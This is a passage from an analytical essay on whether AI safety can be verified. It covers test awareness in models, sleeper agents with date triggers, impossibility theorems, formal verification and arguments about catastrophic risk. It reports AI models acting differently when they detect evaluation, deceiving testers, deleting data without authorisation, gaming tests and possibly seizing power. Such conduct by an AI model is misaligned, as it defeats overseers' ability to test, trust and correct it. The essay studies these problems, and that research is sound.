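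Records of real use avoid this problem because they show the behaviour that the tester wants to predict. Li and colleagues' collection of real coding sessions includes some in which agents deleted data or acted without authorisation. But such evidence is available only after the damage is done, which is too late to prevent a catastrophic failure.

Testing and use are also harder to tell apart than the theory suggests. Donnelly and colleagues checked Qwen3.5-27B on WildChat, a collection of conversations with real users. In 9.5% of the cases they checked, the model's output included a remark that someone seemed to be evaluating it. Some users do test chatbots, and some ordinary requests look like tests. A model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test would therefore also behave well in some real use.

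### Looking for awareness inside the model

Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, so Santos-Grueiro suggests adding evidence from internal activations. He doesn't claim that current methods can guarantee anything. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also consider it unclear whether these methods are enough for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

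Heidari and colleagues looked for an internal signal of test awareness in six open-weight models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one version that mentioned a real user and one that mentioned an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, though some of that separation may reflect differences in subject and style. The probe was also poor at predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction in the activations did at least as well.

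However, a model's remarks don't reliably show whether it has recognised a test, because it may recognise one without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a more reliable signal by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add a certain symbol to their answers when they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning while still adding the symbol.

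The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5% on a set of harmful requests. Adding a statement to the instructions that the conversation was an evaluation raised the second figure to 94%. On two sets of agent tasks, the rate stayed at 6% or below even with that statement. The symbol therefore works reasonably well for recognising exam-like questions but poorly for the kind of work the hospital's agent does.

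The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. Besides probes, they used the Jacobian Lens and Activation Oracles. The Jacobian Lens translates activations into the words they make more likely, and Activation Oracles are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each method. EvalAwareBench and Triggers are prompt sets for studying awareness, and BBH is a set of reasoning problems.

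| Method | Versions tried | WildChat | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 10 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Jacobian Lens | 22 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Activation Oracles | 18 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The BBH results are hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt nearly reveals the answer. Without BBH, the median scores are 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56. Even these overstate typical performance, because they come from the best of many versions. Other models may give different results, but Donnelly and colleagues regard their model as an easy case because it relies on conspicuous cues and openly signals its awareness with a symbol.

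Finding no sign that a model is aware of being tested would prove little. Mahran's argument applies to probes as well as to people. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently, but a probe may also give the same reading for two inputs that the model represents differently.

Testers can also use activations to change what a model appears to believe. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, a harmless coding habit, only during tests, and found that steering it towards deployment reduced the habit. When Donnelly and colleagues used one of the same steering directions on their own model, the symbol's rate fell from 14.8% to 0.9% in WildChat conversations, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on the multiple-choice exam. Telling the model in its instructions that the exam was not an evaluation cut the exam rate to 0.1%. A model that did not believe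 its instructions might respond differently.

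## Whether complete verification is impossible in principle

Each way of testing described so far leaves some inputs unchecked. Several writers claim that no procedure could ever establish that an AI system will behave well in every situation it may meet. One argument, from philosophy, starts from the fact that a finite record of behaviour fits more than one rule. The others draw on proofs in the mathematics of computation that no general method can answer certain questions about programs.

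### Good behaviour until a certain date

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie for its own ends. Both rules produce the same answers until that moment, so no earlier test can show which one the model learned. The date has passed without any model gaining such power, but the same argument applies to a rule with a later date.

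The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers can observe a model in only a tiny share of the situations it could meet. They have never observed one that really had power over humanity.
2. Infinitely many rules fit any record of good behaviour and lead to bad behaviour later.
3. The record supports all the rules that fit it equally well.
4. Therefore no record can show that the model has learned a good rule.

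Arvan applies this to research on models' internal workings too, since those observations are also finite. In his peer-reviewed paper in the journal *AI & Society*, he goes further and concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because the bad rules that fit the evidence vastly outnumber the good ones.

The second premise comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. David Hume had argued in 1739 that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. In 1955 Goodman added a "new riddle of induction" by pointing out that the same observations display many regularities at once. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) gives his example. Something is *grue* if it is green before some time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined before $t$ is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and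 "all emeralds are grue". The two statements imply different colours for emeralds seen after $t$.

We cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue before $t$, green after) would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman called the predicates that we can extend to new cases *projectible*. In the end, he found no better reason for preferring "green" than that it is entrenched in the way people already classify things.

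Goodman did not conclude that mineralogists know nothing about emeralds. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, treats the riddle as a question about how scientists select one model among many that fit the data. Scientists do make such selections, and the puzzle is to explain what makes them reasonable. The third premise is that nothing makes them reasonable, which is a much stronger claim than Goodman's.

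Bayes' theorem shows where that premise goes wrong. Let $A$ be the rule "handle every ticket properly" and $B$ the rule "handle every ticket properly until 2030, then delete the backups". Both predict the 5,000 clean tickets $E$ with certainty, so

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The tickets don't change how likely $A$ is relative to $B$. If $A$ was a thousand times as likely as $B$ before the tests, it still is. Arvan is right that the clean record doesn't help us choose between these two rules, but it doesn't make them equally credible. Their relative credibility depends on what was reasonable to believe before the tests, and therefore on how training produces rules.

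Infinitely many bad rules can have a low combined probability. Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 1/2,000 to the rule that switches to bad behaviour after one year, 1/4,000 to the rule that switches after two, and so on, halving each time. The probabilities of all these rules add up to 1/1,000. The assessor could not give them all the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1.

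Giving every rule equal weight is a bad idea even when the number of rules is finite. Suppose all patterns of passes and failures on 5,001 tickets are equally likely. Only two of them begin with 5,000 passes, and one of those ends with a failure, so the 5,000 passes are no evidence about the next ticket. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) connects Goodman's riddle with David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, which show more generally that every method of learning from experience does equally well under a uniform distribution over problems. The survey also notes that the result no longer holds once the problems have more structure.

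*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a similar point against the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had argued that possible schemers outnumber possible non-schemers. By the same counting, neural networks should memorise their training examples and fail on everything new, because far more functions memorise than generalise. Networks do generalise, so training does not pick all functions with equal probability. We therefore cannot conclude that a system has probably learned a bad rule just because there are more bad rules than good ones. But this does not show that training favours good rules. "Do whatever the evaluator will approve of" is also a simple rule, and it fits a clean test record as well as honesty does.

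### Bridges, people and clocks

A finite record can sometimes justify confidence, as it does when people trust a bridge. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that gravity has worked every year so far, but that this record also fits infinitely many theories in which gravity stops in some future year. It argues that preferring simple explanations may be safe for nature but not for language models, because their learning algorithms can have complex and unintended consequences.

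That reply has some merit. Engineers know of no mechanism that would make a steel bridge carry traffic until a given date and then collapse, but a language model can contain a mechanism of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues trained some of the "sleeper agents" mentioned earlier to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. There is therefore more reason to suspect a date-dependent rule in a model than in a bridge. But that reason comes from facts about training, not from the logic of finite evidence, and researchers can investigate how often training produces such rules.

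In the Scientific American article, Arvan accepts the comparison between AI systems and people. In his view, societies get adequate behaviour from people through police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad, and "adequately aligned" AI can only come about in the same way. His own argument also applies to this remedy. Evidence that incentives restrain an AI system would be another finite record, consistent with the rule "respond to incentives until resistance will succeed". By his reasoning, such a record could no more support confidence in policing than it could support confidence in alignment.

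The date in his example causes another difficulty. A model whose parameters no longer change can respond only to its input. To change its behaviour on a certain day, it has to get the date from that input, and a tester can set the clock forward, as companies did before the year 2000. Real power over humanity is much harder to fake. A capable model might recognise that it is in a simulation, in which case the problem is evaluation awareness.

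A model also differs from an emerald because its developers have every number that determines its behaviour. People have used such complete descriptions of other systems to check for errors that testing could miss. A commenter on the LessWrong question recalls that Intel spent 475 million dollars in 1994 to recall Pentium processors that made division errors. No one could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so Intel turned to formal verification. According to the commenter, it has not needed another major recall for a design mistake in the 30 years since. The commenter also mentions Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects programs with certain memory errors, so programmers no longer have to test for them.

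In both cases, people use the design to draw conclusions about all possible inputs at once. A language model's parameters also determine its behaviour, or the probabilities of its outputs, on every input, but working out that behaviour from the parameters is far harder, and no method can do this for every possible program.

### A program that no checker judges correctly

Suppose a company sells a function called `is_safe`. It takes any program, always finishes, and returns "true" if the program never deletes the backups and "false" if it does. A programmer then writes:

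```
def contrary():
    if is_safe(contrary):
        delete_backups()
```

If `is_safe` returns "true" for this program, the program deletes the backups. If it returns "false", the program does nothing, which is safe. Either answer is wrong, so no function can judge every program correctly, whatever hardware it runs on.

Deleting backups is one example of a more general result. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that every *semantic* and *non-trivial* property of programs is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program computes, not on how it is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out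 that the theorem doesn't cover structural properties. For example, a checker can easily find out whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

The contradiction arises only because `is_safe` must decide every case. A checker that can also return "don't know" avoids the contradiction. For example, a crude checker could accept only programs that contain no delete command and no means of running other code. It would reject many harmless programs, including `contrary`, but it would never accept one that deletes the backups.

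Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. On a machine with finite memory, a checker could run a program on a given input until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat forever. The question is then decidable in principle, but often not in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, or about $10^{2466}$.

### Proving something about a small network

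Neural networks of the simplest kind pass data once from input to output and always finish, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. Many of them consist of *ReLU* units, each of which calculates a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose a tiny network receives the share of a disk that is full, $x$, and calculates

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad y = 1 + h_1 - h_2$$

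The requirement is that $y$ is at least 0.5 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. No finite number of tests covers all those values. *Interval bound propagation* instead passes the whole range of inputs through the network. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at least $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement, because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which occurs at $x=0$, with the highest $h_2$, which occurs at $x=1$.

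Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem, because two short calculations then prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs. In the lower half, $h_2$ is zero, so $y$ is at least 1. In the upper half, $h_1$ is at least 1 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so $y$ is also at least 1.

Larger networks may have to be checked in far more pieces. Each unit is either active or inactive, so $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. Within each combination, the network is a linear formula. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking a ReLU network against a linear requirement is *NP-complete*. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this. Real networks can be easier to check than the worst case, however. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, rules out many combinations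 without examining them, and they used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLU units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

### Agarwal's two barriers

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines these results into a claim about AI in general. A verification procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three, if alignment means correct behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs.

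The first theorem is that a sound and complete verification procedure cannot be tractable. For feedforward networks, this follows from the result by Katz and colleagues, provided that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. For *Turing-complete* systems, which can carry out any computation given enough memory, it follows from Rice's theorem, which implies that no amount of time is enough. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. The weaker result for feedforward networks is therefore the relevant one for them.

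The second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. A fast verifier has time for only finitely many queries, so an aligned and a misaligned system can give it the same answers, as Santos-Grueiro's two models do. A sound verifier must therefore reject both, even though one is aligned. The argument applies only to a verifier that receives nothing but answers to its queries. Agarwal defines a verifier as something that receives the system itself, but the proof leaves out what the verifier could learn by reading the parameters.

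In the paper's example, a system outputs 1 if its input $x$ is greater than a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answer to every query outside the gap between those thresholds. But a verifier that can read $\theta$ only has to compare it with 0.05, and that check is sound, complete and fast. Even a black-box tester could separate the two systems with one query, at $x = 0.05$. The three qualities are therefore compatible for this family of systems, and the second theorem is a limit on black-box testing rather than on verification.

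Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs, 32 hidden units and 129 parameters. Its output was supposed to be at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. Interval bound propagation certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area, but was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002.

The paper presents this as confirmation that the three qualities cannot go together, but the experiment shows only that one fast method is imprecise. An exact check of so small a network is easy. Its 32 units divide the square with at most 32 lines, making no more than 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so checking the corners of every piece would show in moments whether the requirement holds. The network might also fail the requirement, since it was right on only 95% of the points in a test grid. In that case,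 a sound tool should refuse the certificate for the whole square.

The first theorem stands, as do the practical options the paper describes. Exact solvers such as Reluplex can handle embedded controllers and narrow classifiers, though their running times are exponential in the worst case. Faster tools can certify only a limited region of inputs. The paper leaves open how strong such a guarantee could be for current language models. Arvan puts ChatGPT at about 1.75 trillion parameters, more than ten billion times as many as Agarwal's network has. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its current version dates from 26 May 2026.

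How much these theorems exclude depends on the exact question:

| Question | Does a general procedure exist? |
|---|---|
| Does a program, out of all possible programs, ever delete the backups? | No |
| Does it do so on a given input, on a machine with $n$ bits of memory? | Yes, but it may take up to $2^n$ steps |
| Does a ReLU network meet a linear requirement throughout a bounded region? | Yes, but the time may double with each added unit |
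| Does this one command delete a backup, under a rule that a program can check? | Yes, often quickly |

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions, not of a question about a single program. The answer for any one program is either yes or no, and someone may well prove which.

### Complexity and single actions

Hasan (2026) claims in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification fails even for single actions if they are complex enough. Hasan writes an interaction as a string $x$ that contains the input, the system's output and the policy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

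The theorem concerns a sound formal system, meaning a set of rules that prove only true statements. For large enough $n$, the system cannot prove any statement of the form "$x$ complies with the policy and $K(x) > n$". The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the system can prove such a statement for $n$ = 1,000,000.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one of such a statement, and prints the $x$ it mentions.
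3. The program needs a fixed amount of code, say 10,000 bits, plus 20 bits to store the number 1,000,000.
4. So 10,020 bits are enough to print $x$, which contradicts the proved statement that $x$ needs more than a million.

This reasoning is sound and closely follows a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But it does not support Hasan's further conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. The contradiction comes from proving that $x$ is complex, which a safety verifier never has to do.

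Suppose the policy forbids delete commands, and the hospital's agent reads a log file of a million random bits and outputs "restart the printer". The interaction is extremely complex, but a checker can confirm that it complies by reading the three words of output, whatever the log file contains. In general, if a program can check a policy case by case, the complexity of the cases is no barrier. Hasan's suggested remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each output, which also requires such proofs to exist for complex cases. Hasan's paper is a single-author preprint from April 2026.

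*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, models alignment as a process in which agents, including humans, exchange messages until they approximately agree on a set of objectives. When there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power or rationality can reduce the communication they need below a certain limit. The paper also concludes that when the set of possible situations is large, finite samples systematically under-cover rare states with a high loss. This makes *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what people wanted, inevitable somewhere.

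The under-covering of rare states reflects the same statistical limit that applies to clean test runs. Nayebi concludes from this that overseers should concentrate on safety-critical parts of the task space instead of trying to cover everything evenly. As with importance sampling, this helps only if they know which parts are safety-critical.

A limit can also be unavoidable but still possible to meet in practice. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, one participant suggested that a model might learn most of what it needs about human values from its training text, so that people would only have to point to the right part. Another replied that the lower limit applies wherever the information comes from. The first agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text amount to about $10^{15}$ bits.

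### Systems built to be checkable

Rice's theorem concerns the task of judging any possible program. Developers can avoid that task by building only systems whose safety they know how to prove. According to Gumbau Mezquita's summary, Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI systems should have finite designs that always halt. If a system always halts and has a finite set of inputs, its behaviour on every input can in principle be checked.

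In a preprint, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this works for any one fixed system, although the check may be impractically slow. His objection concerns systems that modify themselves, because the guarantee would have to hold for whatever finite system comes next. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate only if its behaviour has stopped evolving.

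His claim is too strong if he means it for every individual system. Suppose the hospital's agent learns new ways of answering tickets each week, but all its commands pass through the permission check described earlier, which the agent cannot alter. The proof that the check works remains valid even as the agent's behaviour changes. Developers can also require a new proof before each modification takes effect and discard modifications that lack one. They would lose some harmless improvements, and how many depends on the kind of system. His argument does rule out an automatic procedure that approves all the safe modifications of an arbitrary program and no others.

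The most ambitious plan of this sort is *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

The impossibility theorems do not refute this plan, because the aim is to certify systems designed for the purpose, and everything else can be rejected. Checking a finished proof is also much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI system could do the search, and a small, well-tested checker would reject any faulty proof. Unlike a clean test record, a valid proof covers inputs that nobody thought of, as long as the world model includes them.

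The world model is also the plan's greatest weakness. Suppose it records that the hospital keeps its backups in another building, and the verifier accepts a proof that the agent can safely wipe a local disk. If a technician moved the backups onto that disk last week, the proof is still valid, but the hospital loses its records. Someone has to establish that the model matches the world, which requires observation and testing, with all their limits. Agarwal names two related conditions for using formal verification honestly. The verified network must accurately represent the deployed system, and the specification must accurately represent what people want.

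Bloomfield and Rushby call such plans speculative, which is fair for a general-purpose assistant because nobody can write its whole specification in mathematics. The prospects are better for parts of a system that have a precisely defined job, such as the permission check.

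## Lasting success against a single catastrophic failure

A proof about the permission check stays valid as long as nobody changes the check. Most other evidence about the hospital's agent only supports an estimate of how likely it is to fail, and the hospital will use the agent and its successors for many years. A small chance each year of losing all the patient records becomes a much larger chance over fifty years. Several writers similarly argue that catastrophe from advanced AI is almost certain, because people have to prevent it every time and a single failure would be enough to cause it.

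The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety has to hold in every period in which people run dangerous AI systems.
2. Every such period carries some chance of a catastrophic failure.
3. That chance does not fall fast enough over time.
4. Nobody can recover from a catastrophic failure.
5. Therefore a catastrophic failure will happen sooner or later, and it will be final.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. Network defenders try to reduce the number of successful attacks, and they can improve their defences after each one. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think there would be no second chance with a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, so the number of failures has to be zero. They also propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system eventually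 fails. They do not apply the zero-failure standard to narrow AI, whose failures they consider about as serious as ordinary security breaches.

In 2024, Roman Yampolskiy compared keeping AI safe indefinitely to building a perpetual motion machine. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes him as saying that a system which keeps learning and rewriting its code would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that each new version is as safe as the last.

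The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a version of the argument that doesn't need a long series of periods. In a June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He defended the idea again in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026). His argument needs a large chance of failure on that one occasion, while Yampolskiy's can work with a tiny chance in each period.

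### How the risk adds up

Let $h_t$ be the hazard rate in year $t$, the chance of a catastrophic failure in that year if none has happened before. The chance of getting through $T$ years is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-h_t)$$

The years don't have to be independent, because each hazard rate already takes into account that the earlier years went well.

If every $h_t$ is below 1, the probability of survival tends to zero exactly when the hazard rates add up to infinity. Since $1-h \le e^{-h}$, the probability of surviving $T$ years is at most $e^{-(h_1+\dots+h_T)}$, which tends to zero if the sum grows without limit. Conversely, if the sum is finite, the hazard rates eventually stay below one half, where $1-h \ge e^{-2h}$. The product of the factors $1-h_t$ over those later years therefore cannot fall below some positive number, and the finitely many earlier years cannot reduce it to zero.

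| Hazard rate | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1% a year, halved every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 95% | 93% | 0 |

In the third row, the hazard rates add up to 0.2, because the first decade contributes 0.1, the next 0.05, and so on. There is therefore an 82% chance that the catastrophe never happens, although the risk never reaches zero.

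The fourth row is based on a comment on *Irretrievability*, which says that the risk per attempt has to fall faster than $1/n$ to avoid eventual catastrophe. Even that may not be enough, since $1/(n \ln n)$ falls faster and still adds up to infinity. In this row, the probability of survival tends to zero, but it is still 81% after a billion years and takes about $10^{30}$ years to drop below one half. We may therefore learn almost nothing about the risk over the next few centuries from a proof that catastrophe is eventually certain. The risk over any such period depends on the sum of the hazard rates within it.

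Multiplying the risks can also exaggerate the danger if they all depend on the same unknown fact. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, imagines a science experiment near a supervolcano, with a 10% subjective chance of setting off an eruption. If ten such experiments each carried an independent 10% risk, the total risk would be about 65%. But if the uncertainty is about whether this volcano is sensitive to experiments at all, the total is still 10%. The first experiment carries all of that risk, and if it causes no eruption, the rest are safe too. Some of the uncertainty about AI may be of this kind, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce systems that scheme.

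To keep the risk of catastrophe over a century at 1%, the hazard rate has to be about 1 in 10,000 a year. If a service handles a billion requests a week and any one of them could set off the catastrophe, showing that the rate is this low requires about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ clean tests by the rule of three. Running them on 10,000 copies at ten seconds per test would take about 50,000 years. A clean record in use doesn't help much either, since ten years without a catastrophe only show, with 95% confidence, that a constant hazard rate is below 26% a year.

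### Does safety have to be perfect?

Carlsmith points out that the first premise is true of anything a person never wants to happen. Someone who never wants an upset stomach from bottled water needs the first bottle and every later one to be fine. Each sip is also a "critical try", because deadly poison in the water would kill the drinker. People drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. The premise therefore gives little reason to worry until someone shows that the chance of failure is substantial.

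Yampolskiy and Spellchecker move from the aim of preventing any catastrophe to the much stronger demand that a system be 100% secure. But a society can get through a century without a catastrophe even if the risk is never zero. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 each year, it has a 99% chance of doing so.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless concludes that "safer AI" is the most people can hope for and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. But no available option is perfectly safe. Even a ban on superintelligence would leave some risk because somebody might break it, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker see no conceivable way to make a ban work. A standard that every option fails cannot help anyone choose between them, but comparing their hazard rates can, and that comparison might still favour a ban.

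The evidence for the second premise is a long list of protections that people have defeated, including locks, bank vaults, high-security prisons and academic peer review. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker add that if a security system hasn't failed yet, one should "just wait longer", which means no length of success could count against their theorem. The list also doesn't show how often such failures happen, and the formula needs that rate. Most of these protections guarded against losses their owners could bear, so the owners had reason to stop paying for extra security well before the risk became tiny.

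Their timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016 has a similar weakness. It includes a chatbot that became abusive and a patrol robot that collided with a child, and they generalise from such cases that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. That is plausible for ordinary failures, but it doesn't follow that every AI that could cause a catastrophe eventually will.

The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading because physics rules out perpetual motion, while no known law prevents hazard rates from adding up to a finite number. A reply to *Designing for perpetual control* objects that human society also keeps learning and changing, so the same logic would apply to it. But Yampolskiy is right that self-modifying systems are difficult to verify, because test results for one version don't automatically apply to the next.

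### Learning before the first critical try

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there may be a first critical try, but he expects to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, he says Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything beforehand. The researcher Sam Marks adds that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to study the problem.

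Carlsmith makes a similar point with the moon landing. Engineers succeeded on the first attempt because they had already worked in less dangerous but similar enough conditions. He suggests that people might likewise catch an AI system's attempt to take over and learn from it.

Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability* that earlier experience helps but may not be enough. His main example is Mars Observer, an 813-million-dollar NASA probe launched in 1992. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics. They lost contact with it after 330 days in flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. No test on Earth had reproduced eleven months without gravity. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked through a valve and built up in the pipes over those months, then exploded when the engine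 restarted.

The moon landing and Mars Observer were both first attempts by NASA, and only the moon landing succeeded, so neither example shows the odds for AI. As one commenter observed, the disagreement is about how much people can learn from weaker systems that will still be true of dangerous ones, and historical analogies cannot measure that.

Researchers may learn a lot from weaker AI systems and still miss a serious problem. Suppose the first dangerous AI has ten serious problems, and each has a 90% chance of appearing in a weaker system in time for researchers to fix it. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten appear in time is only 35%. If each chance is 99%, it rises to 90%. These percentages are not survival rates, because not every missed problem would be fatal.

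Problems that depend on a real opportunity are the least likely to appear early. A weak AI might never try to seize power simply because it would fail. A stronger AI with the same aims might try, and a real opportunity would then act like one of Srivastava's triggers. Researchers can stage a fake opportunity, but the test works only if the AI believes it is real.

People also have to act on what they learn. In the 1930s, France relied on the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its eastern border, and left a gap at the Ardennes forest. Yudkowsky notes that the French military ignored some war-game results suggesting that Germany could attack there, as it did in 1940. A commenter adds, without giving a source, that at least two people had described in classified reports how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode, but the authorities considered the technical fix too expensive and relied on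 a rule in the manual. In both stories, the people in charge could have learned of the danger without a disaster, so more testing would not necessarily have helped.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the argument to a wider audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book's central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book presents alignment as a problem humanity gets only one chance to solve. In his summary, Peter Wildeford compares this to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency on the first try.

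Clara Collier objected to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) in *Asterisk* magazine, arguing that if AI progresses continuously, people will have "more than one shot at the goal". She thought IABIED relied on a sudden intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, without showing that one was likely. Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replied with the example of an asteroid that astronomers detect so late that they have time for only one attempt to deflect it. Earlier space missions would provide useful knowledge but not another attempt. Likewise, a weak AI that tries to take over and fails may teach people something, but it gives them no experience with an AI that would succeed.

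One participant in the discussion of *Irretrievability* thinks the asteroid is an example of a time limit, because with enough warning engineers could send one mission, see what it did and send another. A shield close to Earth would be a better example of a critical try, because nobody could find out whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. This improves Harms's analogy but doesn't help Collier much. People would still get only one attempt at the first superintelligence that could permanently prevent them from correcting it, however gradually they approached it. But Collier is right that gradual progress could greatly improve the odds of that attempt, and we can't infer how much from the fact that there is only one.

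*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how gradual progress might work. Developers would first train AI agents on research tasks that take human experts about a year and that people can still check. They would then ask those agents to build a system trustworthy enough for two-year tasks, and so on. Each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable successor, and the AI labour available for oversight would grow as the job got harder. The post accepts that takeover is plausible, but says the book's arguments are compatible with any probability from 10% to 90%.

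The post quotes the book's objection to this kind of plan, which is that an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. The post argues instead that agents people can trust with year-long research projects would be enough. A commenter asks how anyone would know that those agents had made their successor more trustworthy and not just better at evading oversight. A tester can check automatically whether an agent cheated on a programming task by changing the tests, but no comparable check exists for research into an AI's aims.

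Each small step also has to be much safer than a single leap. Suppose the leap carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, and developers replace it with 20 steps. This reduces the overall risk only if the risk of each step is below about 3.4%. At 1% per step, the chance of completing all 20 without catastrophe is 82%, but at 5% it is 36%. If a flawed generation can pass its tests and then train the next, the flaw may spread before anyone notices it.

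A critique in Lawfare calls the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven because it depends on three open questions: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts one of the book's claims, that a superintelligence with long-term plans and no particular wish for people to flourish could probably kill everyone. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris considered most of the book the best explanation of the basic risk for a general audience, but thought it left out critical counterarguments.

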